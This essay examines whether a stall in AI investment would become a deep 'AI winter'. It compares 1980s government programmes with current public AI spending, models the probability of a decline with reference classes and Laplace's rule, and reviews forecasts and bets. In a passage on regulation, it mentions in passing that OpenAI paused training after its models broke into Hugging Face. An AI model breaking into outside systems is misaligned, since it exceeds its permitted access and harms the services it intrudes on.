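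The European Community followed in 1984 with ESPRIT, an information technology programme. A minister told Parliament that it would cost 1,500 million ECU (the Community's unit of account) over five years, half of it paid by the Community, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 02 March 1984 vol 55 cc378-9W* (1984). One of ESPRIT's five areas was the move from data processing to "knowledge processing systems". CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* calls these systems the key to the next computer generation.

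| Programme | Public money | Per year | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | $417 million | $42 million | Missed its main goals; another programme followed |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | $1 billion | $100 million | Gave way to a programme for supercomputers and networks |
| Alvey, 1983–1988 | £200 million | £40 million | Met most technical aims; did little for industry |
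| ESPRIT, first phase, 1984–1988 | 750 million ECU | 150 million ECU | Continued, with AI in a smaller role |

The four programmes cost governments about $280 million a year, at 1985 exchange rates and using the $68 million that Strategic Computing actually spent that year. Companies were then spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. The programmes' funding was therefore roughly a quarter of private spending at most, and a good part of it paid for things other than AI.

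The Japanese project ended in disappointment. By 1992 the computer industry had moved in another direction, and the government offered the project's software free to anyone, according to a New York Times report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. But Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project was basic research for the benefit of all countries and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* criticises the project's managers for fixing ten years of research in advance, with set phases and milestones, which is a poor way to organise basic research.

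Alvey's difficulties came after the research. Its official evaluation, which Georghiou co-wrote, found that the programme had largely met its technical objectives and had built up a large research community. But few British firms were willing or able to use the results. The Thatcher government disliked paying for anything close to a commercial product, so nobody funded the next step. Georghiou thinks the resulting sense of failure contributed to the second winter. Brian Oakley, who had directed the programme, concluded in *Look Back in Alvey* that paying for research was not enough to build an industry.

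ESPRIT kept its funding best. The Community set aside 1,338 million ECU for its third phase, from July 1991 to the end of 1994, according to CORDIS's *RTD programme in the field of information technologies (1990-1994)*. This was about 385 million a year, two and a half times the Community's yearly share of the first phase. But AI had already lost its prominent place in the programme. For the second phase, which began in 1987, CORDIS's *European strategic programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT)* mentions AI only in a list of basic research topics, beside molecular electronics. European governments kept increasing their spending on computing during the AI winter, so total public funding for "information technology" would not have shown the winter.

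### How DARPA dropped AI and kept its aim

DARPA's self-driving vehicle was the programme's showpiece. In a demonstration in November 1987, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour along a road, four more than DARPA required, and steered around plastic rubbish bins. The next day, a panel of officials and researchers visited the contractor, Martin Marietta. One panel member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, complained that the engineers spent much of their time "shopping" for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration.

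DARPA followed the panel's advice to end development and keep the vehicle as a test bed for other researchers. It cost $3–4 million a year, but few researchers used it. The army had no requirement for such a machine, and one officer objected that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

Jack Schwartz, who had just taken over DARPA's main computing office, doubted the whole approach. He compared it to swimming against a current and preferred to surf, by which he meant waiting for a technology that was already advancing and putting his limited money behind it. An IBM executive had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. He thought government programmes were "a drop in the bucket" compared with sums like that.

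Schwartz chose to back parallel computing. His office's budget for AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Yet DARPA's Strategic Computing program as a whole received its highest annual funding, $132 million, in 1988, the year after the Lisp machine market collapsed.

Supercomputers then attracted far larger sums. For the 1992 budget year, the White House asked Congress for $638 million for high-performance computing across several agencies, $149 million more than the year before. That increase alone was more than Strategic Computing had received in its best year. Officials still wanted the United States to lead the world in computing, but they no longer believed that AI was the way to do it.

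A government today could likewise give up on language models while still aiming to lead in AI. If scaling stalled, officials might move the money to robots, new kinds of chip or a different training method. This would hurt companies that sell language models but might help the field. Schwartz made three of the better AI investments of his time: he raised the budgets for speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, and he began funding neural networks, which DARPA had mostly ignored.

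Strategic rivalry didn't protect the programme from ordinary budget cuts either. DARPA had planned to spend $95 million on it in 1985 but spent $68 million. For 1986 it asked for $142 million, but only $104 million was available after Congress passed a law to reduce the federal deficit. A crash in AI shares would reduce tax revenue, and a recession would reduce it further, so officials might face the same pressure to cut spending just when researchers most needed public money.

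### What governments have promised now

Governments are again announcing large sums for AI and chips. Parliaments have approved some of these sums, while others are targets that include private investment.

| Programme | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | $52.7 billion | Money voted by Congress, mostly for chip factories |
| China's third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) | Capital promised by the state and state-owned banks |
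| Japan's plan for chips and AI, 2024 | ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) by 2030 | Government plan, including loans and guarantees |
| European AI "gigafactories", 2025 | €20 billion | Target for very large computing centres, including private money |
| UK spending review, 2025 | £2 billion | Budget for the government's AI plan |

Only the American and British figures are clearly public budgets, and most of the American money is already committed, because officials had promised nearly all the factory grants to particular companies by early 2025. The European Commission's best-known figure, €200 billion of AI investment, is a target that depends mainly on private investors. President Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, but private companies were to pay for it. In a stall, such private pledges would be among the first withdrawn.

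Governments also buy AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic took in about $200 million from customers in a single day in the third quarter of 2026. Defence orders could keep a small specialist company alive, but they would have to grow enormously to matter to a large developer.

Export controls show how seriously Washington takes the rivalry with China, though they bring AI companies no money. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. American chipmakers lose customers as a result, and fear of stricter controls contributed to the fall in Nvidia's shares in November 2026. The restrictions also give the Chinese government a reason to keep paying for domestic chips even if private investors lose interest.

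Rivalry between the United States and China may also ease. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The talks commit neither side to spend anything, but if they went well, they could weaken the argument that each country must fund AI because the other does.

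### How much of the gap governments could fill

Capital expenditure by the four largest American technology companies is about 2.44 per cent of GDP, or roughly $770 billion a year. If a stall led them to halve it, their spending would fall by $385 billion a year. The table compares that loss with several kinds of public spending.

| Public spending | $ billion a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
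| Strategic Computing, in today's money | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| US federal civilian AI research, early 2020s | About 3 | 0.8% |
| CHIPS Act, spread over five years | 10.5 | 3% |
| All five programmes in the previous table, spread over five years | About 38 | 10% |
| All US federal research and development | About 200 | 52% |

The 10 per cent figure is generous because it includes private money in the European target and public money that governments have mostly set aside for chip factories rather than data centres. Each government would also spend its money at home, so Japan's plan would not fund a half-built data centre in Texas. A new American programme as large as the CHIPS Act would cover 3 per cent of the gap, and one three times as large would cover 8 per cent.

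The United States could afford more if it treated AI as an emergency. Filling the whole gap would take about 1.2 per cent of GDP. NASA's budget peaked at around 0.7 per cent during the Apollo programme, when the country was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon. A government could spend one and a half times that share on data centres, but it would have to justify an investment that some of the richest companies in the world had decided not to make.

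Loan guarantees would make public money go further. If the government guaranteed $100 billion of borrowing a year and expected to lose 20 per cent of it, each year's guarantees would eventually cost $20 billion, and the loans would cover about a quarter of the gap. But the guarantees would work only if companies wanted to borrow. A tax credit has a similar weakness, because companies receive it only if they choose to spend. A 35 per cent credit on the remaining $385 billion would cost the Treasury about $135 billion a year, much of it for data centres that companies were going to build anyway.

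China's position is different because its companies spend less and the state controls most of the banks. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. If Alibaba halved that spending, China's third chip fund, paid out over five years, could make up the difference by itself. Chinese developers might therefore make smaller cuts in a stall than American developers, though from a lower level of spending.

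### Keeping researchers or building larger models

Government money would go much further if the aim were only to keep researchers working. Suppose each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including support staff and a share of the computing. A programme of $10 billion a year, about the rate of spending under the CHIPS Act, would then pay for 20,000 researchers. A bust would also make computing cheaper. If idle chips rented for a fifth of their former price, a university could run five times as many experiments on the same computing budget.

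The programmes of the 1980s were also best at training people. By late 1988 DARPA estimated that Strategic Computing had helped 100 people earn doctorates and 120 earn master's degrees. Those doctorates were about 4 per cent of the ones American universities awarded in computer science in those five years. Companies lent engineers to the Fifth Generation project for three years at a time, so with about 100 places it would have trained more than 300 people over ten years. The New York Times report puts the number in the hundreds or perhaps thousands.

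A determined government could afford the $10 billion that the Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost to develop, but it would be harder to keep paying for frontier training as it grows. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the cost would probably at least double each year even with cheaper chips. If it only doubled, the next three generations would cost $20 billion, $40 billion and $80 billion. The five programmes in the table of current promises total about $190 billion. Spent entirely on training, that would pay for these three generations but not for the one after, at $160 billion.

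Governments would also have less reason than companies to pay for these runs if scaling had stopped working. A public training run might produce a clearly better model if the stall came from a shortage of money. But if returns to scale had fallen, the run would be an expensive way to confirm a known result, and the same money would do more for researchers looking for another method.

### How governments could make a stall worse

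Public money can prolong a stall by keeping people at work on the wrong method. Japan's government kept to its Fifth Generation plan for ten years while the computer industry moved away from it, and the New York Times wrote that Japan's usual patience had become a liability. If a government rescued today's largest developers, thousands of researchers who might otherwise have tried something else would probably keep working on language models.

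Officials can also restrict AI directly. OpenAI chose to pause training after its models broke into Hugging Face, but a worse accident could lead a government to impose a pause lasting years. Rules written for large language models might also delay a successor to those models, since developers would need approval before testing a new method at scale. During the Vietnam War, Congress changed what ARPA paid for without judging whether AI worked. Strict rules could still be worthwhile if they prevented a disaster, which might itself drive investors and customers away.

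Data centres also need permission to connect to the grid. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in the early 2020s because of the strain on supply. In a boom, a company that can't connect in one place will build in another. After a stall, the benefits of AI would be in more doubt, so local politicians would find it easier to refuse new data centres and companies would have less reason to persist.

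A government rescue of AI companies would be unpopular, and the idea has already caused an argument. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the borrowing behind AI chips. She withdrew the word within hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, and pointed out that the country had several frontier developers, so others could replace one that failed.

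That reasoning works for a single company, but it would be harder to apply if all of them were in trouble at once and had borrowed from the same lenders. Denials made during a boom also don't reliably predict what a government will do in a crisis. Still, a government that stepped in to protect banks and pension funds might do nothing for AI research, because it could compensate the lenders and let the developers close their laboratories.

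The end of Strategic Computing shows that even small amounts of support can cause a lot of trouble. Advisers to President George H. W. Bush opposed anything that looked like choosing which industries should succeed, and DARPA's director, Craig Fields, lost his job in 1990 for going too far in that direction. In 1993, critics accused the agency of favouring two makers of parallel computers, Intel and Thinking Machines. Congress's auditors criticised DARPA for spending too much on hardware when the software was still primitive. That August, DARPA dismissed the official who had run the programme, and a year later Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy.

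## How much weight two past winters can bear

None of the differences from the 1980s would rule out a deep decline by itself, so optimists usually rely on all of them together. Pessimists answer that AI's earlier booms ended badly when they disappointed, and that we should expect the same of this one. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much two past winters should count against a list of reasons why this case is different.

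### Choosing the cases

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws an expectation about a new one. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) explains why forecasters should start from one. Kahneman once helped write a school curriculum, and his team expected to finish within 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled similar teams he had known. About 40 per cent had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had ignored this when making his own estimate. The work took eight years. People who plan from the details of their own project overlook most of what can go wrong, but a record of similar projects includes those troubles even if nobody foresaw them.

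It is hard to decide which cases are similar. In *The Logic of Chance*, the Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, and an Englishman with tuberculosis still doesn't know whether to go. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem arises in some form under all the main interpretations of probability.

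The narrowest reference class for AI is AI booms that ended in disappointment. It has about two members, too few for reliable statistics. Gildea's 200 buildout booms are a far larger class, but most of them have less in common with AI, and his study measures share prices.

A known difference can be a good reason to leave a reference class. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts very well whether a man will go to the cinema, but fails when he breaks his leg. We don't need statistics on cinema-goers with broken legs to overrule the formula, because we understand how the injury keeps him at home. But Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and become less accurate.

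Philosophers hold arguments by analogy to a similar standard. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse distinguishes the similarities between two cases from the causal relations within each. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha requires an explicit account of how the shared features were connected to the outcome in the old case, and a check that nothing breaks that connection in the new one. By this standard, a pessimist who points out that AI also had corporate customers and government programmes in the 1980s must explain why these failed to prevent the winter and why the same would happen again.

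In Communications of the ACM, Haigh offers such an explanation for AI's first few decades. A handful of laboratories did most of the work. They needed large, expensive computers and, perhaps most important, produced little with enough commercial potential to attract other sponsors. AI now has commercial products and many more sponsors, but a handful of companies again do most of the frontier work, on the most expensive computers ever built.

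### What two cases are worth

Laplace's rule of succession turns a short record into a probability. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in the next case. The probabilities below illustrate how the argument works and are not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose every disappointed AI boom has the same unknown chance, p, of ending in a deep decline, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After two deep declines in two cases, each value of p gets a weight proportional to p². The average of p under those weights is

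∫p³ dp / ∫p² dp = (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4

With no cases, the rule gives 50 per cent, so the two winters raise the probability only to 75 per cent. They also leave p very uncertain, with a 90 per cent chance that it lies between 37 and 98 per cent. Gildea's record also gives about 75 per cent, but with 200 independent cases the 90 per cent range would be only 70 to 80 per cent.

If only the 1980s count, there is one decline in one case, and the rule gives 2/3. But this leaves out the 1970s, when AI disappointed some of its main funders and, on Haigh's evidence, kept growing. That decade should count as a disappointment without a deep decline, which makes one decline in two cases, or 1/2. How a forecaster classifies a single decade can therefore move the starting estimate from 75 per cent to 50.

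### Five differences or one

Optimists point to five main differences: revenue, models already in use or free to download, a larger workforce, more computing power, and government interest. If the starting probability of a deep decline is 3/4, the odds are 3 to 1. If each difference halves those odds, then by Bayes' theorem it is twice as likely to be present in a boom that ends mildly as in one that ends in a deep decline.

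| Independent differences | Odds of a deep decline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Two | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Three | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| Four | 3 to 16 | 16% |
| Five | 3 to 32 | 9% |

Halving the odds five times is correct only if each difference still halves them once the others are known. Suppose all five are consequences of one fact, that customers pay. Their money pays for researchers, chips and new models, and governments take an interest because the industry is large. Anyone who already knows that customers pay learns nothing more from the size of the workforce. The five differences together then halve the odds only once, and the probability of a deep decline is 60 per cent instead of 9.

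Most of the dispute is therefore about how much the five differences depend on one another. An optimist and a pessimist can accept all five and agree on how much each would matter alone, yet their estimates can still differ by 51 percentage points.

The combined strength of the differences matters more than their number, though. A single difference can do more than halve the odds. If paying customers alone cut the odds by a factor of ten, they would be 3 to 10, a probability of 23 per cent. Nobody can measure that factor from two cases, so any estimate of it has to rest on an argument about causes.

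The differences might also all depend on something that could collapse during the stall, such as customers' spending. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that spending holds up and all five differences work independently, and a 30 per cent chance that it collapses and none of them helps. The probability of a deep decline is then 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 75%, or about 29 per cent, and nearly four-fifths of that comes from the case in which spending collapses. Adding more protections that depend on spending would hardly lower the risk, so evidence about whether customers would keep paying would be much more useful.

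### What would fail together

AI companies' revenue may depend on investment. According to 董's *AI崩盘终极推演*, Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard claimed in October 2026 that about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1 per cent of their customers, and that most of these are loss-making AI start-ups funded by venture capital. If so, much of the two companies' revenue originally comes from investors. Anthropic's dependence on five unnamed customers makes the concentration plausible, but doesn't show that most of the big customers are start-ups.

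OpenAI needs investors. It is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Its expected revenue for 2026 is $35 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Is OpenAI Accidentally Making the Case for Anthropic?* (2026), so it is using about $1.30 of other money for every dollar that customers pay it. Its plan for 2027 assumes that revenue triples, but it ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly 20 per cent below its own outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). Anthropic is less exposed for now. It had positive cash flow in the third quarter, according to finanzen.at, so a halt in investment would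 hurt it mainly as its computing contracts fell due.

Even the largest technology companies increasingly need to borrow to buy more computing power. NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?* (2026) cites a report by the investment bank Jefferies that Amazon had negative cash flow of $35 billion and Alphabet $9 billion in the September figures. Jefferies also credits AI-driven capital expenditure with about two-thirds of American economic growth in the year to September, so a halt would strain public budgets too.

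The table traces what would happen to each difference if new investment stopped.

| Difference | What would probably remain | What would go |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | Spending by customers who pay out of their own profits | Spending by start-ups that depend on investors |
| **Models in use and open weights** | Models that developers have already trained or released | Many of the new open models |
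| **Researchers** | Professors, and staff at companies with other profitable businesses | Many jobs at developers and start-ups |
| **Computing power** | Most installed chips, for two or three years | New chips and data centres |
| **Government interest** | Rivalry with other countries, and money already voted | Some of the tax revenue for new programmes |

The boom has already produced most of what remains. That would help to keep people using AI and give researchers something to work with, but it would do little to bring investors back. The five differences are therefore close to one when the question is whether investment will fall. They are more independent when the question is about use, because a company can run a downloaded model after its developer has closed. In the illustration, two or three halvings might be reasonable for use, which gives 43 or 27 per cent, but little more than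 one would be reasonable for investment.

The markets gave a partial test on 25 November 2026, when shares in Anthropic, Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, OpenAI's backer SoftBank and the companies that rent out AI chips all fell, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The European Central Bank has warned that AI companies' commitments to one another and their shared ownership make their debts harder to judge, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). But share prices overstate how closely the businesses depend on one another. Dell's shares fell 5.7 per cent that day even though it had raised its sales and profit forecasts for the third time that year.

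Bond prices are better evidence of a shared weakness. When Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia, its shares jumped, but the extra interest that lenders demand from companies barely changed, and for Oracle it kept rising, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*. CoreWeave's bonds, issued only in April, traded at about 72 cents on the dollar. Lenders were evidently worried about more than Huang, and nearly everyone building data centres needs to borrow from them.

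Pessimists can make the same mistake of assuming independence, and so overestimate the chance of a crash. Perkins lists six possible triggers, including disappointing revenue, more expensive credit, rising depreciation and stock-market listings that reveal weak accounts, and concludes that a crash is "overdetermined". If the six triggers were independent and each had a 20 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8^6, or 74 per cent. If all six were signs of the same shortage of revenue, it would be 20 per cent. His triggers overlap a good deal, since weak revenue would make lenders more cautious and a company's accounts look worse.

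### Disappointments without a name

The record is biased because people name winters afterwards, and only when a disappointment has led to years of lost funding. Popular histories leave out disappointments that passed within a year or two, so people omit them when counting how often disappointment led to a winter.

The late 2010s are a likely example. In December 2019, *Another AI Winter?* observed that venture funding for AI had stabilised, that publicity aimed at the general public had probably peaked, and that researchers' use of computing power had been growing at an unsustainable rate. Nvidia's shares had been through a moderate bubble that ended in 2018. If a long decline had followed, historians might now date a winter from 2018.

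At least two other episodes could count as disappointments without a deep decline. Machine translation lost its American funding in 1966 while the rest of AI grew, and private investment in AI fell by 28 per cent between 2021 and 2023 and then recovered. Adding these and the earlier candidate to the two traditional winters makes two deep declines in five cases, so Laplace's rule gives a 3/7 (43 per cent) chance that the next disappointment brings a deep decline. If the 1970s also count as a disappointment without a deep decline, the chance is 2/7 (29 per cent).

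A pessimist could fairly object that these setbacks were small and that a stall in language models would disappoint far more people. The usual count overstates the risk because it omits these cases, but we don't know by how much. A fair count would need to define disappointment without regard to what happened next, and nobody seems to have compiled such a count. It might also include forgotten declines in particular branches of AI.

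People forget ordinary market scares even faster. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) describes several sharp falls in AI shares during 2026 that quickly reversed, including one in September after Amodei called for slower development. Chip shares recovered within about a week.

### How long a decline would last

Past winters are an even weaker guide to how long another would last. The downturn after 1987 lasted about six years or about 25, depending on the measure. Without further assumptions, the length of one downturn implies only that the next is as likely to be longer as shorter.

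If every slump has the same constant chance of ending in any given year, there is a 90 per cent chance that the next one will last between one-nineteenth and nineteen times as long as the last. If the last slump lasted 25 years, that range is 16 months to 475 years. If it lasted six years, the range is four months to 114 years. Ranges this wide are useless for planning. A second length would narrow them if it measured the same thing, but Britain's ten years without large-scale funding reflect one government's decisions rather than attendance at American conferences.

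An argument about causes may be more useful than averaging. *Another AI Winter?* suggests that future cycles will be shorter because industry, which now does more of the research, learns from its mistakes faster than universities do. This is plausible for research activity but less convincing for investors' losses, since dot-com companies were also commercial and the Nasdaq still took fifteen years to recover.

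### "This time is different"

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff named their 2009 history of financial crises *This Time Is Different* after the excuse they found people making before one crash after another. Their scepticism is based on eight centuries of defaults and banking crises, which is far better evidence than two AI winters could provide. That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who uses the phrase to explain away rising debts.

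The claim that this time is different is sometimes true. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The government then began insuring deposits, and in 1934 only nine insured banks failed. A forecast based on the previous four years would have been badly wrong, because insurance removed depositors' main reason to rush to withdraw their money. But in 2008 lenders pulled their money out of investment banks and money-market funds, which deposit insurance did not cover. A claimed difference in AI should be judged the same way, by what it would prevent and what it would leave exposed. Open weights, for instance, prevent customers from losing a model but do not protect its developer's shareholders.

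An investment fund goes much further in an Asia Times essay, arguing that history is a poor guide to AI because people can pick past episodes to support almost any conclusion. They can, but the remedy is to choose the cases by a stated rule and include those that don't fit. The fund also has an obvious interest in dismissing past crashes.

The opposite error is to treat a label as a cause. Winter returns each year because the Earth orbits the Sun, but no comparable mechanism makes an AI winter due after a certain number of good years. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, makes the optimistic version of this mistake. He writes that the hype cycle, a curve drawn by the research firm Gartner in which expectations peak, disillusionment follows, and technologies then become productive, "explains much of what is happening." The curve describes a common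 sequence but not its cause. Stringham adds that each AI tool is at a different stage, which makes the idea almost impossible to refute, because a forecaster can match any rise or fall to a stage on some tool's curve.

### What forecasters have predicted

Explicit forecasts of an AI winter are rare, and they measure different things. *Another AI Winter?* gave a 10 per cent chance that AI overall would clearly decline over roughly the next five years, a 40 per cent chance that it clearly would not, and a 50 per cent chance that the answer would be ambiguous, but it set no threshold for a decline. Its readers also discussed a question from the economist Robin Hanson, who had asked a conference audience whether the AI company DeepMind would lose 20 per cent of its staff within a year. Hanson had to explain that he wasn't predicting it. One reader thought a cut in applied work would be weak evidence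 of a winter if research continued. Another replied that a move from applications back to research was exactly what a winter would look like.

The clearest criteria come from a bet made in May 2025 between two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus). *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of the following by the end of 2026:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
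- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000, so he needed a one-in-six chance of winning to break even on average. He put his chance at about a quarter and later cut it to an eighth. Marcus put it at around 4 per cent.

A reader pointed out in the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that by early 2026 both developers had already earned too much for either revenue condition to be met, and Marcus asked for his money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $400 million about every two days. Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value that autumn, but this did not affect the bet. Remmelt had said from the start that a crash was more likely in investment than in subscriptions, so the crash he expected would probably not have met the criteria.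 The bet is therefore weak evidence about a bust, though it is good evidence that revenue was not about to collapse.

Remmelt made his other forecast in August 2024, in a comment on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*. He gave a probability of at least 80 per cent to a large reduction in AI investment and a crash in AI shares within five years, but he gave no figure for "large". Someone can consistently hold both views, because investment can fall a long way while revenue stays above a low threshold.

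In September 2025, the play-money market *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* put the probability of this happening by 2031 at 24 per cent. A yes resolution mainly requires significant action intended to pause AI development, and capability gains that appear to pause for at least 12 months. The judge's decision is admittedly subjective. By the definitions used here, this would be a deliberate stall, and it could occur without any fall in funding.

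The newest forecasts concern a bust. 董 reports that Perkins expects the boom in AI capital expenditure to end in early 2028, with a 40 per cent fall in American technology shares and a mild recession. Stringham cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI infrastructure companies to announce a spending cut within six months. That figure is a share of managers, not the probability of a cut, and a cut by one company would be much less severe than an AI winter.

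Forecasters would do better to ask whether yearly investment in AI will fall by half and stay below its old peak for at least five years. They should ask about the use of AI separately, because investment and use can diverge, as they did in the dot-com bust.
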